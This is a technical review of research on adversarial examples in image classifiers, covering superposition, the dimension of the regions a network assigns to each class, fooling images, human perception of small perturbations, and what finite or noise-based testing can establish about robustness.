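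How much superposition helps the attacker depends on the norm. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, changing the target directly adds only 0.1, so the overlaps make the attack 16 times as effective. But the 80 changes together have an ℓ2 length of 0.89. Changing the target alone by that amount would add 0.89, so under ℓ2 the overlaps improve the attack by a factor of 1.8. For k features spread evenly over m dimensions, the best ℓ2 attack on one reading gains a factor of √(k/m), or 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Bringing the boundary ten times closer under ℓ2 in a single layer would take 100 features per dimension.

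Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the errors grow from layer to layer. If they grew by a factor of 2.2 at each of eight layers, the total growth would be about 550-fold. This would require the changes leaving each layer to line up with the worst direction of the next. The same assumption makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds far too large in practice.

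### Superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x and rebuild it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions. When they stored five features in two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important ones if all the features were usually present. As the features became rarer, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and then all five as a pentagon.

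The row of WᵀW that computes the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …) without superposition and roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, where each ε is a small overlap with another feature that an attacker can use. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient descent often failed to find attacks because the ReLUs were nearly always at zero, so the researchers calculated the strongest attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best way to reduce the average error on sparse features.

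Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a gradient attack that starts from slightly noisy inputs. They trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a feature is present from 100% to 10%. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They don't explain the dip, but a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other.

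They then trained the networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. This lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features, as well as their number, seems to affect vulnerability.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training drops. He made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. He equates the weak features with the non-robust features of 2019. However, his attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 in the sparsest setting. A weak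 feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attack could change it by more than its maximum value, with or without superposition.

In all these toy models, the inputs are the features themselves. Someone attacking an image network can change only pixels and may not be able to adjust 80 features independently.

### Sparse autoencoders and ResNet-18

Nobody has a full list of the features in an image network, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each of a layer's outputs from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed per output, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition.

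The result shows that the robust networks' outputs are easier to describe with a few directions. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of a cause other than reduced superposition, but the outputs could also simply vary along fewer directions. If a layer's outputs varied along only 32 perpendicular directions, an autoencoder could rebuild them perfectly from 32 directions, and there would be no superposition to reduce. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the outputs using each network's mean and standard deviation, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

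Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common quality scores don't always distinguish trained networks from random ones.

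Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder directions active in the last stage of ResNet-18. On average, ordinary images activated 126 and PGD examples activated 351. They would expect this increase if attacks work through many overlapping features, but fast gradient sign examples activated only 128. An autoencoder may also need more directions to describe any unfamiliar output, which could explain the PGD increase.

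A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

which equals F when F features have equal shares. Adversarial training up to doubled this number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones.

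Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, because networks can become more robust while gaining features. The two ResNet-18 results are compatible if ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is demanding enough to force a network to drop features. But neither team measured how much the features overlap, which the attack depends on.

### A formula for the best attack

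Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by treating the classes as the features. In their artificial task, each of k classes has its own inputs, and the true class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The network compresses the inputs into m numbers, h = Ex, and computes each class's score as w_c·h. The team could recalculate the true class after every attack, so a perturbation that changed it did not count as a success.

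To move an input from class s to class t, an attacker must raise the gap between their scores. A perturbation δ changes that gap by (w_t − w_s)·Eδ. For a given ℓ2 budget ε, the change is largest when

δ = ε · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖₂.

The trained networks stored each class's inputs along roughly the same direction they used to compute its score. The best attack therefore changes the inputs of class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), where w_c is the direction for class c, s is the source class and t is the target. Suppose class 1 has direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and the attack goes from 1 to 2. If class 3 has direction (1, 1)/√2, the attack does not change its inputs. If class 3 has direction (1, −1)/√2, the changes for classes 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to −1, 1 and −1.41, so class 3's inputs change the most even though it is neither the source nor the target.

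PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weak evidence about superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the score gap, which PGD would follow in any linear network.

The experiments that varied the number of dimensions are stronger evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.2 as the team added classes.

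| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because more wrong classes can outscore the right one. But this can't explain the whole drop, since the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with only 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1%.

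### Why attacks transfer between some networks

Rotating all the directions in a layer leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks whose layouts differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. To test whether similar layouts lead to transfer, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each class's inputs tended to occur with those of one other class, 33% transferred. When the pattern linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical layouts, and 98% transferred.

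The 5% result counts against any account in which shared evidence is enough for adversarial examples to transfer. Those networks learned the same task from the same kind of data but had different weaknesses because they stored the classes differently. Many features occur together in photographs, which may be why separately trained image networks share weak directions.

### Tests on vision transformers

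Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the predicted effect on each class score, w_c·(w_t − w_s), with the effect calculated from the pixel changes and that score's gradient. They left out the source and target classes because any successful attack must affect their scores. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

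| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and measured effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations support the mechanism, but the first is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten class directions are spread evenly around a plane, any movement that favours the target over the source will affect the other classes in a partly predictable way, so a random movement of this kind would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6.

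The pattern also appeared without a narrow layer. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 6 directions accounted for 95% of the variance instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These results describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

The last column matters most for judging how important superposition is. Stevinson and colleagues also found that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. They point out that accuracy under attack barely changed, so the vulnerability isn't just a result of the network being too small. But reducing the overlap between classes by four fifths also did almost nothing for robustness. Of the images each network originally classified correctly, the network with the narrowest layer still got about 20% right under attack, and the one with the widest got 15%. Something other than the overlap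 between classes must make the wider networks fragile, though it could be superposition in earlier layers.

### Main cause or one of several

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it can explain why perturbations look noisy and transfer between models, why adversarial training has drawbacks, and why robust networks are easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had noted several of these links but were hesitant to say how much superposition matters in practice. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

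Earlier results show that adversarial examples can arise without superposition. Linear classifiers for handwritten 3s and 7s are easy to fool, and they have no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. Frei and colleagues proved that networks can be fragile even when the data have far fewer clusters than dimensions. Superposition could still be the main cause in large image networks, but the evidence is mostly the autoencoder results and the number of phenomena superposition might explain.

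Superposition doesn't explain as well why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images, which is one of those phenomena. Gorton and Lewis propose that they can because the perturbations combine parts of useful features. But suppose a perturbation towards "cat" works by activating unrelated features that overlap with the cat direction. A new network trained on such images would learn to treat those features as evidence for cats, which helps with ordinary photographs only if the features tend to accompany cats. In the toy models, networks avoid overlaps between features that often occur together. This objection isn't decisive, because the vision transformers did place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, closer together.

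The weaker claim has better support, because the artificial task directly links crowding to successful attacks. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and consider it an open question how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

To settle the question, researchers would need to change the amount of superposition in a full-size network without changing its features. Penalising overlaps wouldn't work, because a layer of fixed width can reduce them only so far before it has to drop features. If it dropped the fragile ones, the network would become more robust for the reason Ilyas and colleagues gave.

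A better test would start with an ordinary ImageNet network and train a much wider copy to compute the same features, each in its own nearly perpendicular direction. A second copy, equally wide, would keep the original overlaps, to control for width. Researchers would have to check the overlaps directly, by activating one feature at a time and measuring the change in the others' readings, and then run the same strong attacks on both copies. If superposition is the main cause, the first copy should be far more robust than the second without any adversarial training. If both are about equally fragile, the weakness lies in the features or in how the network combines them. The main obstacle is getting a reliable list of the original network's features, which current autoencoders can't provide.

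## How much of input space each class fills, 2014 to 2026

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched the space of possible images for pictures that mean nothing to people but a network labels with near-certainty. They called these fooling images. Unlike adversarial examples, which must stay close to a photograph, fooling images can be anywhere in this space.

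### Fooling images

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the best image found so far for each class and makes random changes to one of them. The changed image replaces the stored image for any class in which the network gives it a higher confidence score. One form of the experiment changes individual pixels, and the other changes a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns.

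On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds of search produced images that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, though none of them looked like a digit. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool by changing individual pixels. Its median confidence after 20,000 rounds was 21.59%, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the search found static-like images that it classified with at least 99% confidence. When the search used regular patterns instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs. Some of these patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

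Many of the patterns also fooled other networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave about 64% of the patterns the same label as the first. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 21% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet, far above chance with 1,000 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. After 15 rounds on MNIST, the search still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the generator's style.

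Their leading hypothesis was that a network learns to divide the whole space among its classes without learning where real images lie. The region it assigns to a class may then be much larger than the part that the training images occupy.

### Perceptual manifolds

In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure these regions, and proposed that their excessive size is the origin of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

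{ x in [0,1]ⁿ : p(c | x) > p₀ },

the set of all inputs to which the network gives class c with a probability above p₀. For CIFAR-10 they set p₀ at 0.9.

To sample from this set, they start with uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise log p(c | x). After each step they reset any pixel outside the legal range to the nearest legal value, and they stop once p(c | x) passes the threshold. They collect up to a million samples per class.

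They measured the dimension of each set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λₙ of the samples along their n main perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If they vary in only three directions, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 2.2, because the third direction adds little to it.

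The second measure, 2NN, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, the second distance is more than t times the first with probability t⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than 10% further away about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions, and practically never in 500. 2NN underestimates d unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the team treats its high values as lower bounds.

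| Network | n | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, natural images | 2NN, network's region | 2NN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small inputs | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
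| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size inputs | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the team treated as a class all images whose representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to that of a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the regions for meaningful texts. Real photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to simple descriptions, so most photographs of bedrooms are probably outside the "bedroom" region.

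Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the two sets of figures "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently assign to each class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They argue that if a network's "cat" region has nearly as many dimensions as the cube, every photograph of a dog must be close to that region.

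By this reasoning, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions, and across 18 CIFAR-10 networks they did. The relationship isn't tight for individual classes. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become considerably more robust while some of its regions hardly shrink by this measure. Another, with 71.07% robust accuracy, had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. Its samples for these three classes looked like the animals, whereas nearly all samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

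### The distance to an ellipsoid

To show how dimension could affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid that has a random centre in the cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by a mean square of 1/6 in each direction. In the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the random point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

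The team drew the radii from between 6 and 30 to give the full-dimensional ellipsoid about the volume they had estimated for an ordinary network's region. This makes R about 19.3. With d = 20 and n = 3,072, the first term is 509 and the second is zero, so the ellipsoid is about 22.6 away, as far as another random point. With d = 3,060, the first term is only 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, so the distance is 3.6. This estimate is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The paper reports a squared distance of about 50 for full-dimensional ellipsoids, which is a distance of about 7.

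Even a distance of 3.6 is twelve times the length of the perturbations that fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks (about 0.3). The radii matter as much as the dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 would be 21.6 away, almost as far as the 20-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't determine the distance, and offer the ellipsoid only as an illustration.

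They also measured how far the gradient search moved each noise image before it reached the region. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and rose to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, which is more than the formula's maximum for an ellipsoid of n/6, or 512. The measured distances are upper limits on the true distances.

### Dimension, volume and starting noise

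A network's probabilities vary continuously, so every region defined by a confidence threshold contains small balls of images and has exactly 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of samples spreads out. Salvatore and colleagues call it an effective dimension, but they don't discuss what this means for their argument about volume.

The volume could be very small. For example, the pictures in the CIFAR-10 cube whose average pixel value is within 0.00001 of 0.5 form a thin layer that fills just 0.15% of the cube. Yet the layer has a participation ratio of about 3,071, and a random point is typically only 0.3 away from it. Making the layer thinner reduces its volume further without noticeably changing the participation ratio or the distance. A high participation ratio therefore doesn't show what share of the cube a class fills, or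 how much of it a finite set of tests leaves unexamined.

The choice of starting point is a more serious problem, and the paper doesn't address how it affects the dimension estimates. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the ordinary network's samples had one of about 3,060. Those samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their variances cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of uniform noise. The search hardly moved them, so they kept the dimension they started with. If every search had started from the same grey image, they would all have followed the same path to the same result, and the measured spread would have been zero for the same region.

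Starting the searches from noise also contributes to the link between dimension and distance. A short search leaves the noise almost intact, while a longer one can replace more of it with whatever the network responds to. The team repeated the searches from natural images, but compared only the distances, which were slightly shorter. The searches still show that an ordinary network's region for a class passes very close to almost any noise image.

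Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used a method that depends less on the starting point. They took a random flat slice of the cube through a training image of a different class and searched it for an image that the network would assign to the target class with 50% confidence. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least n. So if d is the smallest slice dimension at which the search succeeds, the region of such images has an effective dimension of about n − d. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

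In Fort and colleagues' experiments, however, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption, and the dimension also rose with the amount of training data. This is the opposite of the 2026 trend, though they did not test adversarial attacks. The 2026 paper shares two authors with theirs but doesn't discuss the difference.

A nearby, almost flat boundary could by itself produce such high effective dimensions. If the boundary is 0.3 from an image, then by the √(n/m) rule it is only about 3 away in a random 30-dimensional slice, which the search can reach because its length is not limited. High effective dimension may therefore result from boundaries being close to images, rather than cause that closeness.

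### Which images people would recognise

Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs of a class to represent everything people would confidently recognise as belonging to it, but people also recognise drawings, noisy photographs and cats on strange backgrounds. Suppose a cat fills one quarter of each full-size picture and random static fills the rest. Anyone would recognise the cat, but if the cats' pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, the participation ratio of these pictures would be about 500 instead of 20. A fair comparison would sample the human category and the network's region in the same way, which is difficult because researchers can calculate gradients for a network but not for a person.

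The comparison between networks has a similar flaw. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore includes the typical test image for an ordinary network but excludes it for a robust one. Some of the measured shrinkage may occur because the same threshold is harder for robust networks to meet. The paper reports these confidence levels but doesn't discuss how they affect the trend.

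The evidence across networks is also correlational. As with curvature, adversarial training changes several things at once, and nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to reduce the dimension directly. Salvatore and colleagues therefore say that reducing it "may be a necessary prerequisite" for robustness. They suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension, and networks trained that way would provide a better test.

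### How small perturbations affect people

If people's categories were thin and far apart, small perturbations designed to fool networks should not affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people and three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each person saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a series of high-contrast random patterns, and then chose between the two classes.

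The team made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture as the eye does. Pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, could change by up to 32. Changes of this size are visible, but people with unlimited time generally still name the right class.

People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbations turned upside down, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. In another test, people had to choose between two classes when the picture belonged to neither. They might have to choose "cat" or "dog", for example, for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time.

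Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and participant numbers, and apparently the same data. They estimate that people made more errors than with the upside-down control, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the fall in accuracy as about 10%. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have come from perturbations covering important parts of the picture.

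They then ran three experiments with much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked:

- In one experiment, both were pictures of, say, a cat. The team had altered one to look more like a cat to networks and the other to look less like one, and asked which was more cat-like. The choices matched the networks' 3 to 5 points more often than chance.
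- In another, one version had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
- In the last, the two versions had perturbations towards two different wrong classes, and the question alternated between those classes. The bias was again 5 to 7 points, so people weren't simply choosing the more distorted picture.

With a perturbation of 2 steps, people in the last experiment gave the answer the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the team hadn't used to make the perturbations. People therefore respond to some of the same faint patterns, but far more weakly, and they didn't mistake one object for another. The experiments detected this response only by making the visible content useless for the choice.

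Larger perturbations can change what people see if they are designed with adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal categories. The networks' training budgets ranged from 1 to 10. With a perturbation budget of 30 on the same scale, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Small perturbations made with an ordinary network had hardly any effect. At least for brief glimpses, images that people place in one category also lie fairly close to photographs of other things.

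Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread many of the images that fool the best CIFAR-10 network. They doubt that making networks more human-like will solve the problem of adversarial examples, citing evidence that even primate neurons are susceptible to adversarial attacks.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret fooling images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a network will choose, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to people making educated guesses from a short list of possible answers, using superficial cues such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for these factors.

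### Robust networks and human categories

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether the most robust networks agree with people about unfamiliar images, as they should if robustness and human-like categories went together. Their paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used 1,008 artificial pictures from an image generator trained on ImageNet. A search adjusted the generator's inputs until two robust networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture.

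The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other nine people predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with each answer. But a network with human-like categories could have scored far above the others, and none did.

Results for 17 other robust networks don't have this constraint. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures may still have been unusually hard for these networks, because the search selected pictures that confused similar networks. Among the 17, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

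Reznik and colleagues explain this by noting that adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only within a short distance of natural images. It seems to have some effect further away too, because the searches of Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and still produced less noise-like images for the more robust networks.

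## What a finite set of tests can show

A tester checks a network on some thousands of images, but the network gives an answer at every point of the cube. To count what the tests leave out for CIFAR-10, divide the cube into cells small enough that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reaches from the centre of a cell to every part of it. Each cell has sides of 16/255, and it takes 16 cells to span each of the 3,072 dimensions. Covering the whole cube takes

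16^3,072 ≈ 10^3,699

cells, and the test set has 10,000 images. Even if each image settled the network's answers throughout its own cell, the tests would cover about one cell in 10^3,695.

Even a single image has too many possible versions within the budget to test them all. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a budget of 8 steps in either direction allows up to 17 options for each value. An image with 3,072 values therefore has up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, versions within the budget.

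These counts assume that an answer at one point reveals nothing about the answers elsewhere. Knowing how a classifier works can greatly reduce them. For example, a linear score on this cube has 3,072 weights and one constant, so its values at 3,073 well-chosen points determine it everywhere. A tester who sees only the answers and assumes nothing about the classifier cannot reduce the counts this way.

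*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) makes the same argument about language models. To establish that a model behaves properly on every string up to some length, a black-box tester may need a number of queries proportional to the number of such strings. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token strings. The paper concludes that verification is practical only for sets of strings with exploitable structure, such as those that follow a fixed pattern.

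### What the test images do establish

Suppose the test images are a random sample from the same source as the images the network will be given later, and the network misclassifies a fraction p of images from that source. The chance of seeing no errors in N tests is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Zero errors in 10,000 tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 0.03%. Showing at the same confidence that it is below one in a million requires about three million tests with no errors.

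The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no result, including whether an attack succeeded. The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 73.71%, has a sampling uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way. This range accounts for chance in the choice of test images, but not for the possibility that a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy.

These bounds all concern average performance, which can be excellent even when every test image has an error close to it, as in the concentric-spheres experiment. Brau and colleagues conclude more generally that testing a set of known cases gives no guarantee about untested perturbations.

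### From errors in noise to distance

An error rate does limit the distance to the nearest error if the tests spread out in every direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of these copies that the network misclassifies.

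If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It exceeds d with probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Setting this equal to μ gives

d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, so a 1% error rate under noise of that length implies that there is an error about 24 times closer to the input.

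For boundaries of other shapes, Ford and colleagues used the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Of all error sets with the same probability μ, the one on the far side of a flat boundary grows least when we add every point within a distance ε. The points within ε of an error therefore make up at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

of the noisy copies. This share reaches one half at ε = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error can be no larger than that, whatever the network. The table shows what this requires at σ = 0.1.

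| Median distance from a noisy copy to an error | Highest error rate that allows it | Error-free samples needed to confirm that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 10 million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 780 billion | 2 trillion |
| 1 | about 1 in 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |

Testing the samples for the last row would take about 12 million years at a billion images per second. Real error rates are far higher than these. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images still misclassified 22.5% of test images with noise of σ = 0.15.

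A network's error rate on noisy copies of an image limits how far a typical copy can be from the nearest error. In tests of five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest errors found with PGD were already close to that limit, although PGD may have missed nearer ones. These results suggest that moving the errors much further from noisy images would require the networks to make far fewer mistakes in noise.

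A high error rate in noise can therefore show that a claim is exaggerated. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they disrupted the attacker's gradients. None of them reduced errors in noise, so this test, which takes little compute, would have raised doubts about them. But the limit applies to distances from noisy copies, not from the original image. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, resisted small perturbations of clean digits but did no better in noise.

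A low error rate doesn't prove that errors are far away, because the formula gives only the largest possible distance. Suppose a network's only errors fill a flat layer one millionth of a unit thick, 0.05 from the image. With σ = 0.1, about 3.5 noisy copies in a million land in the layer. At that error rate, the formula allows a median distance of up to 0.45 from a noisy copy to the nearest error, but the true median is 0.08. A thinner layer can make the error rate arbitrarily small without changing the distance.

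A panda image from Ford and colleagues shows how testing with noise can miss the nearest error. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, this rate would place it 0.246 from the original image; a targeted attack found the class at 0.189. An untargeted attack found another wrong class, "indri", at only 0.024.

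### Networks that look stable under noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random perturbations reveal a nearby boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R crosses it with a probability of at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 10^−192 when R = 2r, 3 × 10^−28 when R = 5r, and 10^−7 when R = 10r.

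To test this, they trained small networks to tell two classes apart and attacked each image along its gradient, recording the length of the shortest perturbation that fooled the network. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image for which the attack had succeeded. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with all 1,000 classes. The table gives their results on test images, with medians over several pairs of classes for the smaller datasets.

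| Dataset | n | Images fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
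| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Noise twice as long as the attack almost never worked, even in 2,000 attempts. Noise ten times as long fooled the CIFAR-10 networks far more often than the formula predicts. The attack probably overestimated r, the distance to the boundary, because it followed only the gradient at the original image. If the true distance were 0.6r, 2,000 attempts would succeed on about half the images. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

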